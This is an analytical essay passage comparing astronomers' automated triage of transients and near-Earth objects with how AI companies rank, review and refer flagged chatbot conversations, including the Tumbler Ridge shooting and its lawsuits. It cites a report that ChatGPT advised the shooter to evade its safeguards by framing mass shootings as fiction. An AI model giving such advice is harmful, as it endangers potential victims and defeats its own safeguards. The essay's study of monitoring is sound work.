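The standard rule's raw precision understates its performance, because 53 of its 92 false positives among the held-back sources were real transients that peaked slightly too faint, and the survey often takes spectra of those anyway. Counting them as correct raises precision to about 93%. By the same measure, human scanners reached about 97% in a sample of 327 requests, so BTSbot wasted roughly twice the share of requests that they did.

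BTSbot typically picked out a transient about an hour before the scanners did on the held-back sources, but on the recent sample it requested spectra about a day later than they did. Rehemtulla and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the small sample and partly to extra observations that were available to the scanners but not to BTSbot in that test.

In October 2023, BTSbot selected 296 sources from live data, of which 93% were real extragalactic transients. One of them, SN 2023tyk, became the first transient that software found, classified and reported to the public without human action. BTSbot requested a spectrum, and a robotic spectrograph at Palomar Observatory took it. Another program processed the data, and a classifier called SNIascore identified a type Ia supernova and sent the result to the Transient Name Server, the official public register. By late 2025, the same automated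 process had handled more than 200 others, according to the review by Rehemtulla and colleagues.

The chain can't handle everything, because SNIascore reports only type Ia supernovae. These make up about 70% of the survey's bright transients, and the team expected SNIascore to classify 80% to 90% of these supernovae. That would leave roughly four in ten bright transients for people to classify.

### Why automatic triggers put precision first

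The survey's alert filter lets many false candidates through to avoid missing supernovae. Avoiding false positives matters more when software commits a telescope, because nobody checks the request first and each false positive uses time that a real supernova could have had. Missing a supernova often does less harm, since a bright one lasts for weeks and a human scanner may still find it. After a few months the team gave BTSbot new rules that favour precision, so that it could run with little supervision. About 96% of its selections in the first eight months were real, according to Rehemtulla, Jacobson-Galán and colleagues (2025), in *The BTSbot-nearby discovery of SN 2024jlf*.

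That paper describes a faster version for supernovae within about 200 million light years. It uses a much stricter braai cutoff of 0.7 and requires a match with a catalogued nearby galaxy. The survey must also have observed the position within the previous three and a half days and detected nothing, which shows that the explosion is young. Over 18 months, 77 sources passed, and about 90% were genuine. Most of the false positives were distant transients that the software had wrongly matched to a nearby galaxy. Most of the missed supernovae were in galaxies that the catalogue lacked, so a more complete catalogue would probably help more than a better network.

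A spectrograph began observing SN 2024jlf about 7 minutes after the supernova passed the filter. When people trigger the observation, the wait is typically about a day, because they usually look through the candidates the next morning. The first spectrum, taken about 17 hours after the explosion became visible, showed gas that the star had shed shortly before it died. The gas's spectral features had disappeared by 1.8 days, so a spectrum taken a day later could easily have missed them.

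The software also limits the damage its mistakes can do. It sends no request if the source already has a spectrum, a classification or a pending request, and it logs what it does on the page where people scan candidates, so that they can change the action. An AI provider could copy both safeguards with little effort.

### A probability for near-Earth objects

BTSbot only has to rank supernova candidates against one another. An observatory that also tracks asteroids has to compare very different targets, and a probability is more useful than a score for that comparison. Pneo, a classifier by Singh and colleagues, calculates a probability for near-Earth objects.

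A survey sees a new asteroid as a dot that moves slightly during the night. This gives its direction, motion and apparent brightness but not its distance, so a small rock nearby can look the same as a large asteroid much farther away. Pneo tries a grid of possible distances and of speeds towards or away from the observer. Each combination implies an orbit and a true brightness, which is a guide to size. Pneo then looks up how many near-Earth objects and how many other objects of that kind a model of the Solar System contains, and adds up both numbers over the grid:

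P(near-Earth object) = N_near / (N_near + N_other)

N_near and N_other are the expected numbers of near-Earth and other objects that fit the observation. The base rate needs no separate correction because the model already contains far more ordinary asteroids than near-Earth ones.

The sum has to give distant possibilities more weight because, at greater distances, a given patch of sky covers a larger area and a given range of apparent motion covers a larger range of speeds. The weight therefore grows with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance multiplies it by 16. Digest2, the current program, omits this weighting and mistakes many slow, distant objects for near-Earth ones.

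Singh and colleagues simulated 19,999 tracks at Rubin's depth, 287 of them from near-Earth objects. Pneo's probabilities added up to 284, close to the true count, while digest2's scores, read as percentages, added up to 1,349. When the two programs found the same number of near-Earth objects, pneo's precision was 96% and digest2's was 48%. On 499 real candidates from past years, the gap was smaller, 78% against 68%, because observers remove known objects before they submit candidates. Nearly all the distant objects that past surveys could see, and that digest2 might have misclassified as near-Earth, were already catalogued. Rubin will see many fainter, uncatalogued distant objects, so Singh and colleagues consider the simulation the better guide to Rubin's candidates.

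Astronomers need this improvement. Vereš, Cloete and colleagues (2025) found that from 2019 to 2024, only about half of the candidates on the shared confirmation page turned out to be near-Earth objects, and about 11% never got enough follow-up to decide. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that Rubin could add 129 candidates a night under the present rules, around eight times the current rate, and that about 11 of them would be near-Earth objects. They think pneo could double effective follow-up capacity.

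Pneo is limited by what one night's data can show. In the larger simulations, 540 of 10,550 near-Earth objects got a probability below 10% because they moved much like ordinary asteroids. That was close to the 536 expected from the probabilities themselves. An observatory that ignores everything below 10% will miss these objects, but it can estimate beforehand how many.

### Ranking by expected value

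With a probability for each case, a team can rank its cases by what review is likely to achieve for the time it takes:

priority = probability × severity × chance that action helps / cost of review

Severity is the harm if the suspicion is correct. Ranking cases by probability times severity is enough only when every case takes equally long and action is equally likely to help in each.

Suppose a reviewer has one case of probable harassment and another with a small chance that the user is planning an attack. Suppose also that action is equally likely to help in both.

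| | Harassment case | Attack case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Severity | 1 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 0.6 | 2 |
| Minutes to review | 5 | 20 |
| Expected harm per minute | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The attack case ranks first by expected harm, but the harassment case ranks first by expected harm per minute. If the queue holds plenty of both kinds, a reviewer can cover 12 harassment cases in an hour, with a total expected harm of 7.2, or three attack cases, with a total of 6, so ranking by harm per minute makes sense. But if the reviewer has 20 minutes left and only these two cases, the attack case is the better choice, because starting with the harassment case would leave too little time for the attack case.

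The result is also fragile, because the attack case moves ahead if its severity is above 120 or its probability above 2.4%, and few companies can know either that precisely. A better response is to make the attack case quicker to review. If a five-minute first look cleared nine in ten false suspicions and never cleared a real attack, the average review would take under seven minutes, and the expected harm per minute would rise to about 0.3.

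The chance that action helps can matter just as much. If a ban stops only one in four harassers because the rest open new accounts, but intervention stops half of attackers, the attack case again comes first.

The formula does not yet include deadlines, but astronomers who track near-Earth objects use a version that does. *NEOfixer Targeting Broker* (Christensen, 2021) describes NEOfixer, a service that recommends targets to telescopes. NEOfixer scores an object's importance, confidence that it exists, how much new observations would improve knowledge of its orbit, the telescope time needed to observe it, and urgency. Urgency compares the least telescope time the object would need tonight with the least it would need on any later night. An object that needs 10 minutes tonight but 40 next week, as it moves away and fades, should go first, while one that is getting brighter can wait. NEOfixer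 calculates a separate score for each object, observing station and time, and usually updates it within minutes of new information.

For an AI provider, a case is urgent to the extent that waiting reduces the chance to help. A user who writes about acting tonight should usually come before one with a vague plan for next year, even if the first case has a lower probability. Reviewing the harassment case tomorrow may be just as useful as reviewing it now. If an agent is deleting a customer's records, though, stopping it is only useful within a few seconds, so software has to pause the agent before any reviewer sees the flag.

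Someone also has to set the severities. Astronomers can disagree about them without much harm, because one group may follow up a supernova that another ignores. An AI company sets one scale for all its users and may be tempted to rate an embarrassing case above a more harmful one. A written scale that outside specialists helped draw up would make this harder, especially if the company published it. Reviewers shouldn't choose severities case by case, since changing a severity from 100 to 130 is enough to reorder the queue above.

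### Where AI flags go

A telescope request is nearly always for more data, but AI flags call for very different actions from case to case. The table gives one way to sort them.

| What the flag suggests | Destination | Cost of a mistake | What software can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for prohibited content | Refusal | The user rephrases or goes without an answer | Refuse |
| Repeated or serious breaches | Action on the account | The user loses access, perhaps to paid work | Apply a short restriction |
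| Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Specialist team | A legitimate researcher loses access | Block the reply and pass on the case |
| Sexual exploitation of children | Child-safety team and an official report | An innocent person may face investigation | Match files already known to be illegal |
| Suicidal thoughts or another crisis | Crisis support | The user sees a message they didn't need | Show a helpline and adjust the reply |
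| A failure of the AI system | Engineers | An engineer loses some time | Pause the agent and file a report |

Automation suits actions that are easy to reverse. A wrong refusal is annoying, but the user can try again, and a paused agent can resume once its owner confirms the instruction. A permanent ban or a report to the police is much harder to undo. A monitoring system can therefore use the same score to refuse a request at a low threshold, impose a temporary restriction at a higher one, and request human review before anything permanent.

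Crisis support also needs automation because so many users are involved. If about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, giving each of them five minutes of human attention would take about 2,800 full-time staff. Software can show all of these users a helpline, so that staff handle only the few cases of immediate danger.

Specialists are scarcer than general reviewers, so sending them the wrong cases wastes time that is harder to replace. A general reviewer may not be able to tell a student's question about a virus from a step towards making it more dangerous, but can often spot fiction or a school assignment. Letting a general reviewer clear those cases first would save a biologist's time, provided the reviewer passes on anything uncertain.

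System failures should be grouped before they are ranked. A faulty update might cause 1,000 flags for deleted files, which an engineer would treat as one case. Its severity should include the harm to customers who would otherwise hit the same fault next week. Action is likely to help, since one repair protects them all. If a user tricked the model, the flag should also go to the team that handles accounts.

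Child safety has the best published figures. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 it gives for the same months of 2025. More users, better detection and more abuse could each explain part of the rise. Both counts include repeat reports about the same image and supplements to earlier reports.

OpenAI's child-safety team reports every instance it finds, whether an upload or a text request, and immediately bans the account. It looks for known material by hash matching, partly against a library from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, and uses Thorn's classifier to look for new material. When there is evidence of continuing abuse, the team investigates further and sends NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling.

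OpenAI thus leaves much of the ranking to others. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement, and the supplements help it see which are urgent. A mistaken report could do great harm, but a hash match can still justify largely automatic handling because people have already checked the original file and false matches should be very rare. A classifier's judgement of a new image is much weaker evidence, so a person should look at the image before a report goes out.

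### Many brokers and one private pipeline

Rubin's seven brokers duplicate some of one another's work, but when several groups search the same data with different methods, one can find what another missed.

The Zwicky facility detected the supernova SN 2023ixf, in a nearby galaxy, about 14 hours before anyone reported it. An early version of BTSbot gave it a score of 0.84 within minutes, but automatic follow-up was not yet running. Koichi Itagaki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, found the supernova independently and reported it, and another team took a spectrum within an hour.

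Singh and colleagues found a similar gap in Rubin's early data. Pneo gave high probabilities to seven near-Earth objects in the data, but nobody had sent Rubin's detections of them to the Minor Planet Center, the international register. Four first reached the register 11 to 16 days later, from other observations.

Sharing also helps astronomers avoid repeating one another's follow-up. They run many independent searches but keep a common record of what they have found and plan to do. NEOfixer takes account of what other observatories plan to observe, and *NEOfixer Update* (Gibbs, 2025) counts 160 registered telescopes. The European Space Agency's near-Earth object centre (NEOCC) plans to retire its own ranking and recommends NEOfixer instead, according to its *Priority List*.

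Each AI company, by contrast, runs one private pipeline. If its classifier never flags a certain kind of threat, no outside group can find the missed cases in the same data. If one company bans a user, that user can also move to another company, which then has no record of the earlier behavior.

Companies already share some of what they need for child safety. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) reports that engineers from several technology firms met at OpenAI's headquarters to work on common tools. OpenAI has called for better reporting and coordination between providers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026). Thorn's library works well for sharing because a fingerprint identifies a known file without passing on the file or anyone's conversations. Attack plans can't be matched this way because each person will word theirs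 differently.

Sharing the conversations themselves would expose private writing to more people, and most of that writing would come from users who had done nothing wrong. Sharing the names of suspects could be worse. Astronomers can use a shared list on which half the candidates are wrong, because a mistake wastes only some observing time. If AI companies shared a list like that, a novelist flagged by mistake at one company might lose access to all of them and have to appeal to each separately. Sharing names is defensible only for serious cases that people have confirmed, and only if every copy of the record can be corrected.

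Independent triage needs less disclosure. A company could let outside reviewers run their own classifier inside its systems, on conversations with names removed by software, and compare the results with the company's flags and with random checks of unflagged cases. Some conversations would still identify their writers, so the reviewers would need strict limits on what they could take away. But a second team with a different method could find cases that both the company's staff and their classifier miss, and only the company would need to know which accounts were involved.

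## Human review and the decision to act

Outside reviewers would bring a second opinion, but they would still have to read through long lists of cases, and people make predictable mistakes when they are looking for something rare. Astronomers have moved staff away from routine scanning, though mostly for reasons other than these mistakes. AI companies cannot go as far, because some of their decisions are too serious to leave to software.

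### What astronomers look at

An astronomer scanning candidates sees much the same evidence that the filters used, laid out on one page per source. The three cutouts come first, and in them a real source should look like a round spot about as wide as the stars in the image, while a poorly aligned subtraction often leaves a bright half beside a dark half. In the light curve that follows, a smooth rise over a few days suggests a young supernova, and years of irregular flickering suggest an active galactic nucleus. A deeper colour picture from an older survey shows whether the spot lies in a galaxy or on a faint star that the catalogue missed. The astronomer then saves the source or moves on, often within seconds.

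Scanners miss things too, as they twice did with the fast explosion AT2020xnd, though in fairness its rapid fading was not yet obvious.

Scanning the next morning is too late for some of the most informative spectra. The workload will also be a problem with Rubin. If it discovers a million supernovae a year, or about 2,700 a day, one person spending 20 seconds on each would need 15 hours to scan a day's discoveries, not counting false candidates.

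Software therefore increasingly handles the ordinary bright supernovae. People spend more of their time checking its work and handling what it does badly, such as transients that SNIascore can't classify and objects that look unlike anything in the training data. As a result, interesting objects make up a larger share of what people review, which probably makes reviewers better at spotting them.

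### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures, roughly as an airport screener looks for a weapon in a bag. They changed only the share of pictures that contained a tool, keeping the pictures equally hard.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed |
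|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up looking sooner.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, they let people correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. People had got into a rhythm of pressing "no" and noticed the tool a moment too late. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with harder pictures, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

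The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. These six knew they were in a study, which may explain part of the gap.

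Not every study finds that rarity has an effect. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and saw no significant change in radiologists' accuracy. However, they measured how well the readers could tell abnormal images from normal ones, averaged across all possible thresholds. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) concluded that rarity mostly leaves this ability intact but makes people demand stronger evidence before they say "yes", a change that an average over thresholds would not show.

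Demanding more evidence for rarer events is partly sensible, because their prior odds are lower. But when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, reviewers should accept weaker evidence, and people seem to find this hard to do when asked. Several of the 2007 team's attempts to get volunteers to say "yes" more readily failed.

Most of this research uses pictures, and reading a conversation is a different task. However, Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, found a prevalence effect when people checked emails for malicious ones. The four-stage cascade in the earlier example passed 93 of the 100 harmful conversations to reviewers, in a list where about one case in ten was harmful. If the laboratory miss rate of 16% carried over, reviewers would miss about 15 of the 93, roughly twice the 7 missed by the software.

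### Too many alerts

Long lists cause a separate problem, alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because most alerts have turned out to be useless. Axelsson predicted it for computer security, and evidence has since come from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of these warnings in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of them.

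A doctor may be right to ignore a poor warning, so a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to isolating fatigue. Among primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones. The study was observational, so some of the drop could be due to sicker patients, who trigger more reminders and leave less time for each.

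*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that many of the alarms security analysts called false were technically correct. The software had detected what it was built to detect, but an employee had a legitimate reason for the activity. A flag on the novelist's murder scene is the same kind of alarm. A more accurate detector of violent language would still flag the scene, and reviewers would still learn that such flags rarely matter.

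### Arranging the reviewers' work

This evidence suggests four practices for an AI company's review team, though none of them has been properly tested on chatbot conversations.

The company can plant known harmful cases among the real ones. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose reviewers get 1,000 cases a day, of which 10 are harmful. Adding 100 invented harmful cases raises the harmful share from 1% to 10% and the workload by a tenth. Based on the laboratory figures, reviewers would then miss one or two of the 10 real harmful cases instead of three. Reviewers need to learn promptly which planted cases they missed, because the method that worked in the 2007 experiments used short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback. The software must also remove planted cases before anyone bans an account or calls the police.

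A second reviewer helps, but the company has to decide which cases that person rereads. If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful cases independently, only 9% get past both. To get that benefit, the second reviewer has to reread everything the first one cleared, which nearly doubles the work. Rereading only the cases headed for a ban or the police takes much less work, but it catches wrongful actions, not missed cases. Either way, the second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, and both need the full conversation so that they don't make the same mistakes for lack of context.

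When flags surge, the number of cases sent to reviewers should stay fixed. At five minutes a case, a reviewer can handle 96 in an eight-hour day. If the number of flags doubles and the team tries to read them all, even the most serious cases get only two and a half minutes each. It is better to raise the threshold temporarily and review a small random sample of the cases below it, so that the company has some idea of what it is leaving unread.

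Finally, reviewers should see the evidence before the classifier's score. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. If reviewers record a provisional judgement before the score appears, they can still use the score, and the company can see how often it changes their minds.

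### Tumbler Ridge

All of these practices help reviewers notice a harmful case. In the best-known failure of AI monitoring so far, they had already noticed it.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for breaking its rules on violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. It described these events in a letter dated 26 February 2026 from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that staff had considered alerting Canadian police.

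On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column by a Korean lawyer, 정 (2026).

After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI passed the account to the police.

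O'Leary's letter says that in June 2025 OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for referral required. It also says that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. The public version of the policy, from April 2026, keeps the words "imminent and credible risk" and adds the same flexibility. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

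The letter dates the change to "several months ago", which probably puts it before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. If it did take effect before the shooting, OpenAI had this user's case on file and a standard under which it would have reported her, but apparently did not apply that standard to her case.

An AI company that changes its referral criteria should review the accounts it has already banned, starting with the most serious, just as Rubin kept low-scoring detections to rescore later. The Canadian government later asked OpenAI to do this for the past year's flagged messages, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the minister that reassessments were under way, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. It would be worth publishing how many more accounts the new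 criteria pick out, since 20 would mean a small change in OpenAI's policy and 20,000 a very large one.

In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

### The lawsuits

Families filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in California in April 2026, and students and staff filed 30 more on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. The province wants OpenAI to cover costs such as policing, health care and a new school. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province also wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

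Its complaint makes eight claims. The first is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. This claim rests on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The security writer Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. Other claims concern the product, including that its design was defective and that it helped the shooter.

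OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. A further motion, filed weeks earlier, became public in nearly complete form on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). In it, OpenAI says it has no duty to warn like the psychotherapist's. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has made a similar argument in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

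| Question | OpenAI | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Did it ban the account and not tell the police? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the chats justify a referral in June 2025? | No, they fell short of its threshold at the time | Yes, safety staff saw a credible risk and recommended one |
| Who decided against it? | Denies that its global affairs team blocked a referral | Leaders overruled the safety staff |
| How did she get a second account? | Its detection of repeat offenders missed her | OpenAI carelessly let a dangerous user return |
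| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | It refused more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times | It accepted and reinforced her violent thinking |
| Did the law require a warning? | No | Yes |

Only the first row and the existence of the second account are undisputed. The claim about the global affairs team comes from the September lawsuits. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the suits and OpenAI's denial. Altman admitted in his apology that nobody called the police, but that does not settle whether the law required a call. Nobody has shown that a call would have prevented the shooting.

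The counts of refusals and referrals to help don't rule out harmful answers, because a user can get 1,800 refusals and still receive a few. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively.

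More of the evidence is becoming available. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history. On 3 December the judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats secret and ordered that the court papers quoting them be released on 8 December, with the practical guidance on weapons removed. The two sides still have to settle what happens to the complete logs. Those logs should show how specific the June 2025 messages were, which is the most important factor in judging whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable.

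### The threshold after review

Detection worked in this case. The classifier flagged the account, people read it, and they judged it serious enough for a ban. The prevalence effect doesn't explain the outcome, at least not in its simple form, because nobody overlooked the case. (Reviewers who have read thousands of violent fantasies that came to nothing may also start to demand more evidence before they call the police. That is plausible, but there is no evidence that it happened here.)

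The dispute is about a second threshold, for action outside the company. Neither a better classifier nor more reviewers would have helped. The lawyer 정 makes the same point and adds that even if a case falls below an internal threshold, the law may still have required action. The court may have to decide whether OpenAI set that threshold in the right place.

정 also describes an incentive not to monitor, because a company that looks for dangerous conversations may end up with more legal responsibility than one that never looked. If courts hold companies liable only for threats they found, a cautious lawyer might advise them to look less. Any duty to report would therefore work better alongside some duty to monitor. 정's own proposal is that companies decide in advance who makes the decision and by what criteria, and keep a record of the reasons that nobody can alter. At Tumbler Ridge, such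 a record would at least have shown who made the decision.

The cost rule for flags can be adapted to this threshold. Write *p* for the probability that the user will attack, *h* for the chance that a referral prevents the attack, *L* for the harm of the attack and *F* for the harm that a mistaken referral does to an innocent person. A referral does more good than harm when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *h* × *L*)

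Suppose an attack would do $10 million of harm and a referral would stop half of such attacks. If a mistaken referral leads to a frightening visit from the police and does $50,000 of harm, the threshold for referral is about 1%. If it leads to weeks in jail and a lost job, and does $500,000 of harm, the threshold is about 9%. All of these figures are guesses, but they show how much the threshold depends on what the police do. Even a defensible threshold can be uncomfortable, because at 9%, ten out of eleven people referred at the threshold would never have attacked anyone.

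"Imminent and credible" gives no probability, and reviewers could reasonably take it to mean anything from 5% to more than 50%. Nobody can measure *p* precisely for one person, so a number in the policy would suggest more precision than exists. Worked examples of cases just above and just below the threshold would probably make reviewers more consistent than a number would.

### What 200 referrals can tell us

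OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, a little over two a day. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose the countries, the kinds of threat, the arrests and charges, the figures for earlier quarters, or the number of users or conversations the referrals came from.

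Without outcomes, the count can't be used to calculate precision. If 180 of the 200 users were planning violence, OpenAI's referrals are very accurate, and it may be too cautious about making them. If 20 were, nine in ten referrals sent the police after someone who wasn't planning violence. The count can't be used to calculate recall either, because 180 correct referrals could be most of the users planning violence or a small fraction of them. A rise next quarter would be as hard to interpret as the rise in OpenAI's child-safety reports, and could also come from a lower threshold for referral.

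With 900 million weekly users, 200 referrals is roughly one for every 4.5 million users. This rate shows that referrals are rare, but it doesn't measure how rare attackers are.

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with two news reports. One concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida, probably the one described in Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In that case, a man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and he had noted the places she often went. The police arrested him after OpenAI's report, and he was sentenced to eight years' probation. The other report concerns a Brazilian case in which the arrest came on 19 June, before the third quarter began, so that referral cannot be one of the 200. Even if both cases counted, two successes chosen by the company couldn't establish a success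 rate.

OpenAI should be able to publish better numbers. Its transparency page already gives exact counts of government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI would itself make more than 400 referrals to the authorities in six months, far more than the number of emergency requests it reports. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months, but has not committed to particular figures. The most useful ones would be the number of cases that reached in-depth investigation, the share that OpenAI referred, and what the police concluded. The police won't always tell OpenAI their conclusions, and it can be hard to tell afterwards whether someone was harmless or was deterred from an attack. Even with many outcomes listed as unknown, these figures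 would be far more informative than a single total.

### The arrest in Brazil

A referral can lead to a person's arrest whether or not it was justified, as the Brazilian case shows. Over about two months, a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo exchanged messages with ChatGPT that the police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho* reports that the police arrested him one day before he intended to act.

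He spent 54 days in detention and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators what the man had typed but not ChatGPT's replies.

In one message to ChatGPT, quoted in BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, a man wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, and that the person had refused because the boy was a child. In another, he asked where his desire to kill people came from. Read alone, the second message could come from a man describing what he intends to do or from one who is frightened of himself and asking for help.

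If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the omission could matter a great deal. A user's message "and where does he hide the body?" would look like planning if ChatGPT had just refused to help with a murder, but like fiction if it had just written the second chapter of a thriller. The replies can also count against a user who keeps pressing after several refusals. A prosecutor needs both sides of the exchange at least as much as Anthropic's newer classifier does. Experts interviewed for *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed that the complete conversation is important.

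A referral to the police should include both sides of the relevant conversations and note anything the company left out. Privacy is a weak reason to send as little as possible here, because once a company has handed over a user's most incriminating sentences, withholding the other half of the exchange does little to protect that user.

### How readily to call the police

The case for referring more people is strong. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI now says it would report an account like the shooter's. A person wrongly reported can sometimes be cleared quickly, but deaths can't be undone. If the Brazilian police are right, a referral saved a child with a day to spare. A ban alone may do little, since the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened another account, and it leaves the one organisation that had noticed the danger unable to monitor the user.

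Critics of a lower threshold start with the harm to people wrongly reported. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that such users could face police investigations "or worse". Geist also doubts that the obligation would stop at chatbots. Technology companies also handle emails, text messages and stored documents, so the same reasoning would have them monitor nearly everything people write. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

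Geist would judge a company by whether its process was sound and whether it followed that process, and would require it to publish its referral standards and yearly totals. If the standards turn out to be too strict, the government could set common ones. This proposal addresses secrecy well but is less convincing as a response to Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI may have followed its process correctly and the process may have been wrong.

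The formula also leaves out harm to people who are never referred. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop mentioning them to ChatGPT for fear of the police, and so see no helpline and get no encouragement to talk to a doctor. OpenAI's standard for calling the police concerns harm to others, but frightened users can't be expected to know exactly what it covers. Roughly 1.35 million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If one in 1,000 of them kept quiet out of fear, that would be about 1,350 people a week, compared with about 16 referrals. The one in 1,000 is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the real effect. Some users might also switch to a system with no monitoring. OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge shooter's use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after she complained about its newer, safer replies and said she would use another AI model.

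The police can also review only a limited number of referrals. They can take 200 a quarter seriously, particularly when these are spread over several countries. If AI companies sent 20,000, mostly about harmless people, officers would learn to dismiss them, as doctors often dismiss drug warnings, and the real threats would get less attention than they do now.

An AI company could send uncertain cases to specialists in threat assessment who have no power to arrest anyone. Much of this disagreement rests on the assumption that the company can only ban someone quietly or call the police. Astronomers rarely go straight from a first alert to the largest telescope, and first make an observation that takes fewer resources. According to the law clinic CIPPIC, Canada's talks with OpenAI reportedly covered a version of this referral system, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations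 and decide whether to notify the police. The company could refer cases to them at a much lower probability of a real threat than it would need for calling the police, because a mistake would do less harm. Those experts would still read private conversations, so the arrangement needs strict limits on what they may keep. It is also too slow for someone who plans to act tonight, whose case should go directly to the police.

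## Measuring what the system misses

Threat assessors and police can judge only the cases that reach them. If a detector never flags a dangerous user, nobody opens a case, and the company's records for that user look like those of millions of harmless people.

Reviewing flagged conversations is enough to measure precision. If reviewers review 1,000 flagged conversations and confirm that 90 are harmful, precision is 9%. To calculate recall, the company also needs to know how many harmful conversations its system failed to flag. If there are 10, the system found 90 of 100, and recall is 90%. If there are 9,910, it found 90 of 10,000, and recall is 0.9%. The reviewers' results would be the same in both cases.

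Singh and colleagues could count pneo's misses because they tested it on asteroids with catalogued orbits. Nobody has a catalogue of dangerous conversations, so an AI company has to estimate its misses indirectly.

### Planting known cases
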